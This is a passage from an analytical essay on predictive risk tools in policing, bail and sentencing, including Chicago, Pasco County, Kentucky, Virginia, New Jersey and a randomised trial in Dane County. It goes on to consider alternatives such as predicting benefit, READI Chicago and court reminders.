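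Chicago looks most like a case of misspecification. The police department wanted to prevent shootings, but it put likely victims and likely attackers on one list, although they need different kinds of help or attention. Saunders and colleagues report that this caused problems for officers, and that a later version showed each person's risk factors so that police could choose a suitable response. We would expect such a correction if the department had stated its own goal badly. The lack of guidance was a separate problem, because a commander could know exactly who will be shot and still not know how to prevent it. According to Fortune (2016), John Hollywood blamed implementation more than the idea of predictive policing.

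The evidence for value capture is weak. Researchers watched 48 presentations by commanders at the department's crime-review meetings, and more than two thirds didn't mention the list. Solving shootings was already part of police work, so officers seem to have used the list to pursue an existing goal rather than adopting a new one.

A conflict of interest is harder to rule out. In a few of those meetings, senior officers suggested looking for ways to detain listed people for longer, which someone at risk of being murdered would not expect from a protection programme. The study doesn't show whether the officers cared more about removing these people from the streets than about keeping them alive, or believed that jail would do both. The conflict would be much clearer if the department had given every district money for outreach and commanders had still chosen arrests.

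### Pasco County's home visits

The Sheriff's Office in Pasco County, Florida, began a predictive policing programme in 2011. Its 2018 manual, which the Southern Poverty Law Center quotes in a court petition, describes a programme that "attempts to eliminate crime before it happens". Part of the programme used an algorithm to list "prolific offenders", many of them under 18, and deputies then visited the homes of people on the list.

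The Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,500 of these checks, according to Brewminate. Deputies also gave families citations for long grass, missing house numbers and unvaccinated pets. One father, Robert Jones, said in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* that deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in a year. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times.

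Jones and three other residents sued in March 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm. When it announced the case, the Institute for Justice (2021) reported that a former deputy had said his orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". The lawsuit then brought internal documents to light. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, quotes an email in which a deputy said the aim was to make people on the list either leave the area or end up in prison. A colleague's performance review listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main accomplishment, and his supervisor praised him.

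The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial, for $105,000. The court had already found that the Sheriff's written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left open whether deputies applied them unconstitutionally to these families. In the settlement agreement, published by the Institute for Justice (2024), the parties state that the checks went beyond what the law allows any visitor to a home and interfered with family relationships. The Sheriff also promised not to bring back a similar programme. Wilson, who works for the plaintiffs' law firm, writes that the Sheriff admitted violating the Constitution, but the Sheriff also denies liability in the agreement.

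Pasco is the clearest conflict of interest among the cases here. Deputies wanted some of these families to leave, and a supervisor approved when people lost their homes. Better predictions would not have protected them, because even a correctly identified future offender has an interest in keeping his home, and so do relatives whom nobody had scored. The wider public's interests conflict with the deputies' too. If a family moves to the next county and its son steals a car there, Pasco's crime figures improve but the number of thefts stays the same.

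Misspecification may also have contributed. "Eliminate crime before it happens" sets no limit on what deputies may do to a family, and a sheriff who wrote it might have been appalled by the evictions. The supervisor's praise is evidence against that reading, but one supervisor doesn't represent a whole office. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which documents to publicise, and the Sheriff's lawyers argued that the other side had picked a handful of bad encounters out of hundreds.

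Value capture is also possible. Deputies who joined to prevent crime may have come to judge their work by checks, citations and evictions. To find out, we would need to know how they treated such families before they had a list, and whether they kept up the visits after seeing that crime hadn't fallen. Internal records might help, but the Sheriff's Office withheld some of them. According to Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida appeal court ruled in a separate case that the office had broken state law by refusing to release documents about the programme.

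## Do deployed tools achieve what their deployers wanted?

Chicago's list is a poor test of whether prediction can help, because most police commanders had no plan for using it. Bail is a better test because judges must decide what to do with each defendant whether or not they have a score, and the officials who adopt these tools usually want some mix of fewer people in jail, fewer missed court dates, less crime and smaller racial gaps.

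### The case from New York City

The strongest evidence for prediction comes from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied about 750,000 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail. The model mainly predicted missed court dates, because judges there are supposed to base the decision on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

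The judges had jailed about a quarter of the defendants, and nobody knew what those people would have done if released. For the citywide simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. They then repeated the simulation assuming that the jailed defendants were more dangerous than their records suggested, and the model still did better than the judges. The model also did better in their comparison of lenient judges with strict ones.

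With the same number of people in jail, the model reduced the simulated rate of missed court dates by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the city could have kept that rate unchanged and jailed 41.9 percent fewer people, about 15 of every 100 defendants instead of 26. The paper's summary calls the 24.7 percent a reduction in crime, but the main simulation counts missed court dates. In separate checks, arrests for violent and other crimes also fell, and the model could achieve these gains while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants.

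Most of the improvement came from people the judges had misjudged. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a comparison like this can be unfair to judges. A judge who also wants to keep a parent with her children or a man in his job will deliberately release some people with high scores, and a researcher who counts only missed court dates will record these choices as mistakes. They call this omitted-payoff bias. They could test for some of the omitted aims, such as avoiding violent crime or racial gaps, but court data don't show whether a judge was thinking about someone's children.

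The simulation also removed the judges. Courts that adopt these tools leave the final decision to judges, so the gains depend on what judges do with the scores.

### Kentucky's scores and recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* The version of the score that took effect in March 2011 gave each defendant 0 to 24 points and rated 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. That June, a new policy required judges to consider the rating and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

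Megan Stevenson evaluated the policy with data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests didn't fall. After accounting for differing regional trends within the state, she found that the policy had no effect on racial gaps in detention. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) conclude that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

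Stevenson measured the effect of the whole policy, while Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. This was possible because judges already had access to the score before June 2011. She compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases, which then began to come with a recommendation against money bail, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail rose by 50 percent among the low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

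Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy required them to look. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the rest, she attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase to the recommendation itself, for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Decisions without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges learn nothing from being told that such people are low risk.

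Her explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to whoever wrote the recommendation. The results are consistent with this, but also with judges simply doing what the state had asked.

Albright's large effect and Stevenson's small one are compatible. A defendant who would have paid $200 for release goes home either way, so dropping the money requirement changes the outcome only for people who couldn't or wouldn't pay. Albright's data also stop in 2013, before much of the effect had time to fade. In a 2019 paper on the same policy, Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants at moderate risk.

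Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA on 1 July 2013. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime by defendants on pretrial release had fallen by close to 15 percent while more defendants were released. This claim comes from the tool's developer and rests on comparing six months with an earlier period, so anything else that changed in Kentucky could have contributed. Kentucky had also used a score before the PSA, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't show what a county without a score would gain by adopting one.

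### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to keep many low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first checked whether judges used the scores. They compared nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to incarceration with otherwise nearly identical offenders who scored just too high. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

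Stevenson and Doleac then compared how outcomes changed for offenders the policy covered and for those it didn't. The scores had moved prison time from low-risk to high-risk nonviolent offenders, but the total stayed the same, so the state did not get the reduction in incarceration it wanted. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version (2024), they also report no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Because the policy applied only to certain offenders and changed little else for them, these results are better evidence of the tool's effects than a comparison of a whole state before and after a reform would be.

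One reason for the disappointing result is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Judges were free to depart from the scores, and the tool raised a young defendant's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to an older defendant's. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points, and young people's sentences would have grown by 53 percent relative to older people's instead of 12 percent.

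The state had assumed that prison should be reserved for the people most likely to reoffend, but judges also thought that a 19-year-old deserved less blame. Kleinberg and colleagues worried about omitted payoffs like this one, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that it led earlier studies to overstate how often judges predict badly. Whether the judges undermined the policy or corrected it depends on whether the state really wanted more teenagers in prison.

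Stevenson and Doleac tested other explanations. One was that prison made people more likely to offend afterwards, cancelling out its benefit, but incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. Another was that the score predicted reoffending poorly. Even a model they built themselves explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. It could still sort many defendants by risk, though perhaps no better than judges already did.

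Racial gaps didn't clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where judges relied on the scores most. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

For sex offenders, the policy had the opposite of its intended effect. Average sentences got shorter, even though the scores could only lengthen the recommended sentences. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the reductions outweighed the increases. Many judges mentioned the fear of being blamed if someone they released reoffended, and a low score may have helped them justify the shorter sentences they already thought were right.

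### New Jersey's package

New Jersey's bail reform is often presented as a success for risk scores, and the state did reduce its use of jail. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019), from the research organisation MDRC, compared outcomes after the reform began in January 2017 with those predicted from earlier trends. The number of people who spent ten or more days in jail fell by a third, according to Law360's *NJ Bail Reform Sees Strides Despite Growing Pains*, which also reports that Arnold Ventures, the developer of the Public Safety Assessment, paid for the evaluation.

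But the state introduced the PSA at the same time as it nearly eliminated money bail, began monitoring released defendants, set time limits for trials and created a new power to hold dangerous people without bail. Redcross herself called the changes "an ambitious package of reforms" in The Press of Atlantic City's *Bail Reform Has Led to Fewer Arrests, People in Jail Pretrial*. A state that abolished money bail without adopting a risk tool might have reduced its jail population just as fast, and the report's comparisons cannot rule that out.

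Some of the improvement can't have come from judges reading scores, because a judge sees a score only after an arrest, and police were making fewer arrests. Advancing Pretrial's *A Deeper Look* describes this drop, which was mostly in arrests for minor offences such as public disorder, and a rise in citations.

The first evaluation also covered only part of what the state wanted. It measured arrests and time in jail, but not whether released defendants came back to court or committed new crimes. According to MDRC's *Study Finds New Jersey’s Pretrial Reform Shows Early Signs*, New Jersey now detains defendants "only when they pose a public safety risk". Shorter jail stays are not evidence of that, because they don't measure how dangerous the remaining detainees are.

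### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best test so far took place in Dane County, which includes Madison. The county wanted to know whether the PSA would help with racial gaps and other concerns. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab showed the PSA's scores and recommendation to the judge, prosecutor and defence lawyer in a random half of first hearings, and to nobody in the other half. The judge, formally a court commissioner, then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which requires no payment.

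*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports final results showing that the scores changed some decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45 percent got a signature bond when the court had the score, compared with 58 percent when it didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for nearly all of the difference.

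None of the outcomes that the county cared about changed significantly. Defendants committed new offences in 28 percent of the cases with scores and 27 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail and racial gaps didn't change significantly either. Both halves of the cases went through the same court in the same years, so the trial can separate the effect of the PSA from that of other reforms. But judges got the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't measure their effects separately.

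An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, also found little overall effect. It gave tentative evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In 2025 members of the same group published *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which uses interim data from the trial to test whether judges made fewer mistakes with the PSA.

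| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge was more lenient than the PSA | 195 | 162 |
| Judge was harsher than the PSA | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation agreed with it somewhat more often. Judges imposed cash bail in about 25 percent of cases whether or not they saw it, but the PSA changed which defendants got cash bail.

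To count mistakes, the researchers needed to know how many people given cash bail would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe. They used the random assignment to get around this problem of selective labels:

needless cash bail = everyone who would behave well on a signature bond − those who got one and behaved well

The rate of needless cash bail is the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond minus the share who got one and did behave well. Courts can count only the second group. But because chance decided which cases got scores, the first group should make up about the same share of cases in both halves of the trial, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one half's error rate from the other's. If 60 percent of defendants in scored cases got a signature bond and behaved well, compared with 58 percent in the other cases, researchers would estimate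 that the scores reduced needless cash bail by 2 percentage points.

The PSA made no significant difference to how often judges were wrong. Without a judge, it would have made more errors than the judges did, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well. This second finding rests on a calculated range for the PSA's performance rather than on observed decisions.

The comparison is slightly biased against the scores. The county's grid recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, so following it would inevitably have produced more false alarms than following the decisions of a judge who imposed cash bail in 25 percent. A different grid might have done better with the same scores. The researchers also tested a large language model on its own, and it too did worse than the judges. A 2024 version of the paper already reported that result, so it is weak evidence about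 today's much stronger models.

A trial like this can also miss an effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Wisconsin data to simulate judges whose response to a score depends on the other cases they see. If a judge learns from the scores that missed court dates matter a lot, and applies this to defendants without scores, the difference between the two halves of the trial will understate the scores' effect. The simulations show that such behavior could distort an estimate, but they don't establish whether it did in Dane County.

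### Why a good ranking may change little

A score can reduce crime before trial only if the judge does something different because of it, and only if that difference changes what the defendant does. Roughly,

offences prevented = share of decisions that change × share of those defendants whom the new decision stops from offending

Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of people arrested in Dane County would behave badly on a signature bond but not with cash bail. The other 95 percent would behave the same either way. The PSA moved 13 in every 100 defendants with a score of 5 from signature bonds to cash bail. If 5 percent of those 13 were people whom cash bail could deter, the PSA prevented offences by fewer than one defendant in 100. A trial would need tens of thousands of these defendants to detect a change that small.

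A perfect prediction of who will offend would not have solved this, because the people most certain to offend may be the ones bail can't deter. Danser and colleagues also think the PSA was a weak predictor in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. They call both explanations their best guesses.

In Virginia, prison did prevent some crime, so the first half of the formula is a better explanation there. The tool recommended alternatives to incarceration for some nonviolent offenders, but judges sent more than half of them to prison or jail. *Judging Risk* examines why officials so often use these tools inconsistently, looking at judges' attitudes as well as their sentences. Some overrides reflect other values, as with young defendants. Others may have practical causes, such as a shortage of places on drug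 treatment programmes.

Judges' own incentives can also affect whether they follow a tool's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The algorithm was presumably no more accurate in election season, so these judges were probably responding to the risk of bad publicity.

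This helps explain why the tools' effects fade. A new policy brings attention, training and perhaps some pressure from above, and a judge may feel she has to justify departing from it. If nobody has asked her to after a few years, she can go back to deciding as she did before. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk tools can carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for ignoring them. But a penalty would also discourage the overrides that protect young defendants, and in Dane County it would have pushed judges towards worse decisions.

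### Compared with judges on their own

Unaided judgement is also flawed. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. He tested whether any set of priorities, including ones that depend on a defendant's race and age, could explain a judge's decisions if her predictions were accurate. Leniency towards the young therefore can't account for all of the errors in New York, though it may account for some.

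Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges, and its choices were better than the judges' own. The model had learned their general approach but not whatever made them treat similar defendants differently from one day to the next. This suggests that much of what judges noticed in the courtroom misled them.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges did better than the PSA. The New York model was more flexible than the PSA's sum of nine factors. The researchers also tested it at the judges' own jailing rate, whereas Dane County's grid was stricter than its judges. The two groups of judges may also have differed. A county deciding whether to buy a tool can't assume that its judges resemble either group, and it can find out only by testing the tool in its own courts.

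Existing practice can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Virginia's judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences even before they had risk scores. The tool therefore did not cause all of the racial gaps that remained after it was introduced, and rejecting it would not have eliminated them.

If a court mainly wants fewer people in jail, the evidence favours changing the default decision over improving the prediction. Kentucky's recommendation against money bail changed decisions even for people whose low risk was already obvious, and long jail stays in New Jersey fell sharply as the state nearly abolished money bail. Both states used risk scores, so neither shows that a court could do as well without them, though a court doesn't need an algorithm to identify misdemeanor defendants with clean records and release them.

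## Is there a better objective, or should none be set?

A deployer unhappy with its risk tool could repair the data, predict something other than risk, use predictions to offer help instead of restraint, or stop scoring people. Repairing the data changes the least, because the deployer keeps making the same decisions and only looks for a better record of the wrongdoing it wants to predict.

### Better labels

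In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) predicted who would be shot in Chicago, which is a better label for gun violence than who is arrested for it. In the early 2010s, police there made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than 10 percent of non-fatal shootings, so a model trained on shooting arrests would partly learn which cases police solve. Nearly everyone with a gunshot wound gets medical care, and Illinois requires health workers to report these wounds to the police, so the records cover almost all victims, whatever their race.

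The model still relied on flawed police records. It used 1,411 facts about each person, including the arrests and injuries of people connected to them through earlier crimes. Even so, its scores were calibrated for Black people and did not exaggerate their average risk of being shot in the next 18 months. It may have slightly overestimated the risk for Hispanic people with the highest scores. Leaving race out of the model barely changed the results.

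Removing a questionable predictor can make a model less accurate. Of the 4,244 people with the highest scores, 486 were shot. When the researchers removed each person's own arrest history from the model, its top 4,244 included 432 victims. Arrests are a distorted measure of what people do, but they still help predict who is in danger of being shot.

A good label doesn't correct every distortion in the inputs. Heller and colleagues point out that a model can be right about each group on average and still rank people within a group wrongly, for instance if police stop people far more often in one Black neighbourhood than in another. The model also can't score people who have had too little recent contact with the police, and these made up a third of the people shot in Chicago during the test period.

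Courts can't easily copy this fix, because a judge wants to know who will shoot someone, and hospitals don't record that. Heller and colleagues warn that their results give no reason to treat the risk of being shot and the risk of shooting someone as interchangeable.

Developers can also be clearer about the conditions their predictions assume. Some past defendants got reminders, some were supervised and some got no help. A tool trained on all of them predicts what happens under that mixture, so its predictions may become less accurate when a county expands or cuts its services. Liu and colleagues describe models that predict what would happen under one stated decision, such as release without conditions. A judge still can't tell from that prediction whether a different decision would help.

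### Predicting what an intervention would change

What a deployer usually needs to know is the difference its action would make:

expected benefit = E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]

X is what the deployer knows about a person. Y(0) is 1 if the bad outcome would happen without the intervention and 0 if it wouldn't, and Y(1) is defined the same way for the case with the intervention. E is the average among people with the same X. The first term is the person's risk if the deployer does nothing. An ordinary risk tool can estimate at most this term, and it leaves out the second.

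Suppose a court has enough staff to phone 100 defendants before their hearings, and must choose among three groups of 100.

| Group | Would miss court without a call | Would miss court with a call | Missed dates prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed address or working phone | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| Have a phone but often forget | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Seldom forget | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The court would prevent 2 missed court dates by phoning the riskiest group and 20 by phoning the people who often forget. The people at highest risk gain least because most calls never reach them. A caseworker who went out to find them might help them much more, so each person's expected benefit depends on what the court offers.

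The formula also corrects the D/H rule for jail, in which D is the cost of detention and H is the harm of the crime. That rule assumes that detention prevents the crime completely. Without the assumption, a court should jail a defendant only if

E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X] > D/H

If jailing someone does 20 units of harm and the crime would do 80, jail is justified only if it lowers the chance of the crime by more than 25 percentage points. If a month in jail would cut one man's risk over the next two years from 60 to 50 percent, the court should release him. It should jail a man whose risk would fall from 30 percent to zero, even though he is half as likely to commit the crime if released.

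Liu and colleagues discuss a programme in which officials in one US state scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits, and made those with high scores attend employment services and training. A 2003 study found that the scores were more accurate than those in other states, but had no general relationship to how much the services helped.

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a grid based on the PSA recommended supervised release, meaning electronic monitoring, for defendants above a certain risk. Monitoring seemed to reduce missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, so risk was a reasonable guide to whom to monitor within each racial group. But the estimated reduction was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic ones. A county that wanted to prevent as many missed dates as possible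 with a fixed number of monitors would probably put more of them on white non-Hispanic defendants. Whether that would be fairer depends on how much an ankle monitor is a burden and how much it is a way to stay out of jail.

Benefits are much harder to estimate than risks. The Cook County figures come from comparing similar people whom officials treated differently, so they could be wrong if officials had reasons for the difference that aren't in the data. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but it needs many people to estimate an average effect and many more to identify who benefits most. Good labels matter here too, because supervision could seem to harm people it helps if it leads officers to notice more offences.

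A deployer may also have moral reasons to allocate help by risk, such as a belief that the worst-off people should get help first even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues accept this, but want officials to make that moral case openly instead of presenting the choice as efficient. They also cite research, including a case study of unemployment in Germany, which suggests that when help is very scarce, adding places usually does more good than choosing more carefully who gets the existing ones.

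### Jobs and therapy for men in danger

False positives matter less if a high score leads to an offer of help. Heller and colleagues' model gave its highest scores to 500 people, and 83 of them (16.6 percent) were shot within 18 months, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. The other 417 were not shot, and the 500 included only 2 percent of Chicago's shooting victims. Jailing all 500 would take away 417 people's liberty for nothing, whereas if they were offered jobs, the main loss would be places that other people could have used. Heller and colleagues estimate that a programme that halved the risk of these 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

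Heller and colleagues oppose giving the scores to police for this purpose, because police programmes usually try to restrain future shooters, whereas the model predicts future victims. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they write that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" such use.

A closely related model helped choose men for READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative), which Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023). They randomly assigned 2,456 men to either an offer of a place or a control group. READI offered 18 months of paid work and group cognitive behavioural therapy, in which men practised less harmful responses to dangerous situations. The model picked some of the men, local outreach workers referred others, and the rest were leaving prison or jail. Nobody gave the police information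 about the men the model picked.

These methods did find men in great danger. For every 100 men in the control group, there were 11 cases of a man being shot or killed over 20 months. Many of the men were also willing to take part, and 55 percent of those offered a place came for at least one day.

The effect on violence is less clear. The trial's main outcome, an index combining the three measures below, did not change significantly (p = 0.26). The p-values in the table adjust for the number of outcomes tested.

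| Outcome | Change, all participants | Change, outreach referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | 65% fewer (p = 0.13) | 79% fewer (p = 0.03) |
| Times shot or killed | 12% fewer (p = 0.8) | 43% fewer (p = 0.08) |
| Arrests for other serious violence | 11% more (p = 0.7) | Slightly fewer, very uncertain |

The 65 percent drop amounts to 2.2 fewer arrests per 100 participants, from a base of about 3.4, so chance could account for much of it. The measure also misses most of the violence the programme was meant to prevent, because Chicago police make arrests in so few non-fatal shootings. Shootings are so harmful, though, that Bhatt and colleagues estimate savings to society of $182,000 to $916,000 per participant, compared with a cost of about $52,000. *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up based on interviews,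 says evaluations like this one have demonstrated that such programmes work. The trial supports the weaker claim that READI is promising and probably worth repeating.

READI also gives some evidence on whether the riskiest people gain most. The men the algorithm picked had higher predicted risk, on average, than those outreach workers picked, but they showed no clear decline in violence. The decline among outreach referrals came mainly from men who also had above-average risk scores. Finding the men the programme could help seems to have required both a high score and an outreach worker's referral.

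Nobody knows why. Outreach referrals were about 40 percentage points more likely to start the programme, but this was true at every level of predicted risk, so it can't explain why mainly the higher-risk ones benefited. The groups were also small, and the estimates for the algorithm's referrals were especially imprecise because fewer of them took part. If the pattern holds, a city that chose participants by score alone would spend its money on men in extreme danger without making them much safer.

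Risk scores would still help researchers find out what works. Heller and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 680 people to detect a halving of shootings if it recruited from the top 1 percent of scores, but 1,092 if it recruited from the next 1 percent. In a low-risk group, too few people would be shot for researchers to see a difference.

### Reminders that need no score

Some help is cheap enough to give to everyone. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) studied New Yorkers who had received a summons for a minor offence such as carrying an open container of alcohol. About 40 percent missed their court dates, which led to a warrant for their arrest. The summons form gave the defendant's height and hair colour near the top and the court date at the bottom, and it mentioned the warrant only on the back.

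The researchers helped the city design a form with the date at the top and the warning in bold on the front. They then compared people who got one of a police officer's last old forms with those who got one of the same officer's first new ones. The new form reduced missed court dates by 6.2 percentage points, from 47 percent.

Next, they randomly assigned 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number to get either no texts or three texts in the week before court. Without texts, 37.9 percent missed court. The texts reduced this by 8 percentage points on average, and by 9.9 points when they combined a warning about the warrant with a prompt to make a plan. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the new form and the texts led to 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

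These defendants seldom faced jail before trial. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 5,709 clients of a public defender's office. The reminders, which didn't require the office to score anyone, reduced the share of clients jailed over a missed court date from 6.6 to 5.2 percent and the share with a warrant from 12.1 to 9.7 percent, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How text messages can help keep people out jail*.

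The New York text reminders prevented about a fifth of missed court dates, and the people who came because of a text were not trying to flee. In separate experiments, Fishbane and colleagues found that members of the public were more likely than criminal justice professionals to think that people miss court on purpose, and that this belief made them less supportive of reminders. A court that shares this belief may buy a tool to predict flight when it needs a better summons form.

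About 30 percent of the New Yorkers who got text reminders still missed court. A court might reasonably use predictions to decide which of these people to offer a lift or a visit, provided it tested whether the lifts and visits worked.

### Would scored people choose a different target?

Residents of the neighbourhoods where READI operated were consulted on how it should use the algorithm, and men offered a place could turn it down. Being able to refuse gives scored people some protection against a badly chosen objective, because they can stay away from a programme that does nothing for them. Defendants lack this protection because they can't refuse detention.

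Jorgensen and colleagues involved people earlier, before a police force had picked a tool. They held a one-day workshop in the UK with 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives and 4 academics. Small mixed groups rated 13 police uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. Four groups rated tools that predict whether a person will reoffend, and all four called them unacceptable. It was the only use rejected by every group that rated it. All three groups that rated crime-hotspot mapping would have allowed it with rigorous checks.

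The participants objected to predicting reoffending at all, not just to the way existing tools do it. They doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime, and they thought bias in arrest records would carry over into the scores. But they accepted that developers could instead ask what would help a person not to reoffend, which might be housing, a job or rehabilitation. This is close to the change from predicting risk to predicting benefit that Liu and colleagues recommend considering, and the groups reached it without needing technical knowledge.

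Giving people a say changed the target, at least on paper. It is less clear whether the people being scored would have made the same choice. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on racism, so the community representatives already worked on racial bias. Half the participants came from the police. Participants also received information sheets on each tool's known risks before they rated it. Families of people killed by someone on bail might have chosen differently.

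The participants also had reservations about prediction meant to protect people. Two groups rated tools that predict who will become a victim of crime "unacceptable", and three rated them "medium". Jorgensen and colleagues note that police often fail to record what they did to protect someone, so cases in which they prevented violence can look low-risk in the data.

### The case for refusing

Civil-society groups now have to show that a predictive tool does harm. Wang and colleagues want to reverse this burden of proof. They would treat any machine-learning system that bases decisions about individuals on predictions of their future as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids seven flaws. Their summary of the argument gives examples of each flaw.

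| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a high risk score, can make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from the goal | A health tool predicted costs instead of medical need |
| The training data don't match the place of use | The PSA's data included far more violent reoffending than some places that use it |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had an AUC of 0.63, although its maker had claimed at least 0.76 |
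| Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of a similar one in Allegheny County |
| People can't effectively challenge decisions | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

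The kidney score illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its link to a goal once people use it as a target. Wang and colleagues give a longer example in which the imaginary state of West Dakota replaces its minimum driving age with a score for accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but then families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass decide they are safe drivers and take more risks.

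Wang and colleagues argue that if a developer fixes each flaw as it comes up, the fixes remove what made the tool attractive. For example, an agency may buy a tool to save staff time, but a fair appeal needs staff to look into each case and explain the decision, which takes up much of the time saved.

Wang and colleagues also reject an influential defence of prediction by Kleinberg and others, who compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. That decision requires only a forecast, because you already know what an umbrella does and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real problem of this kind in their analysis. Jailing a defendant isn't one, because it can change what they do later.

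Wang and colleagues examined eight prominent systems, including COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, and report concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in each one. Some of the evidence is partial because developers disclosed so little. That is a good reason to ask them to disclose more, but partial evidence doesn't establish that all eight systems have all seven flaws.

Their definition also covers the algorithm that picked men for READI. Its developers could answer several of the objections, because they predicted a well-measured outcome, ran a randomised trial and let men refuse. They would find it harder to show that good predictions led to good decisions, since the algorithm's own referrals had no clear benefit. In practice, the proposal requires developers to justify each use of prediction rather than banning them all, and some uses might meet that requirement.

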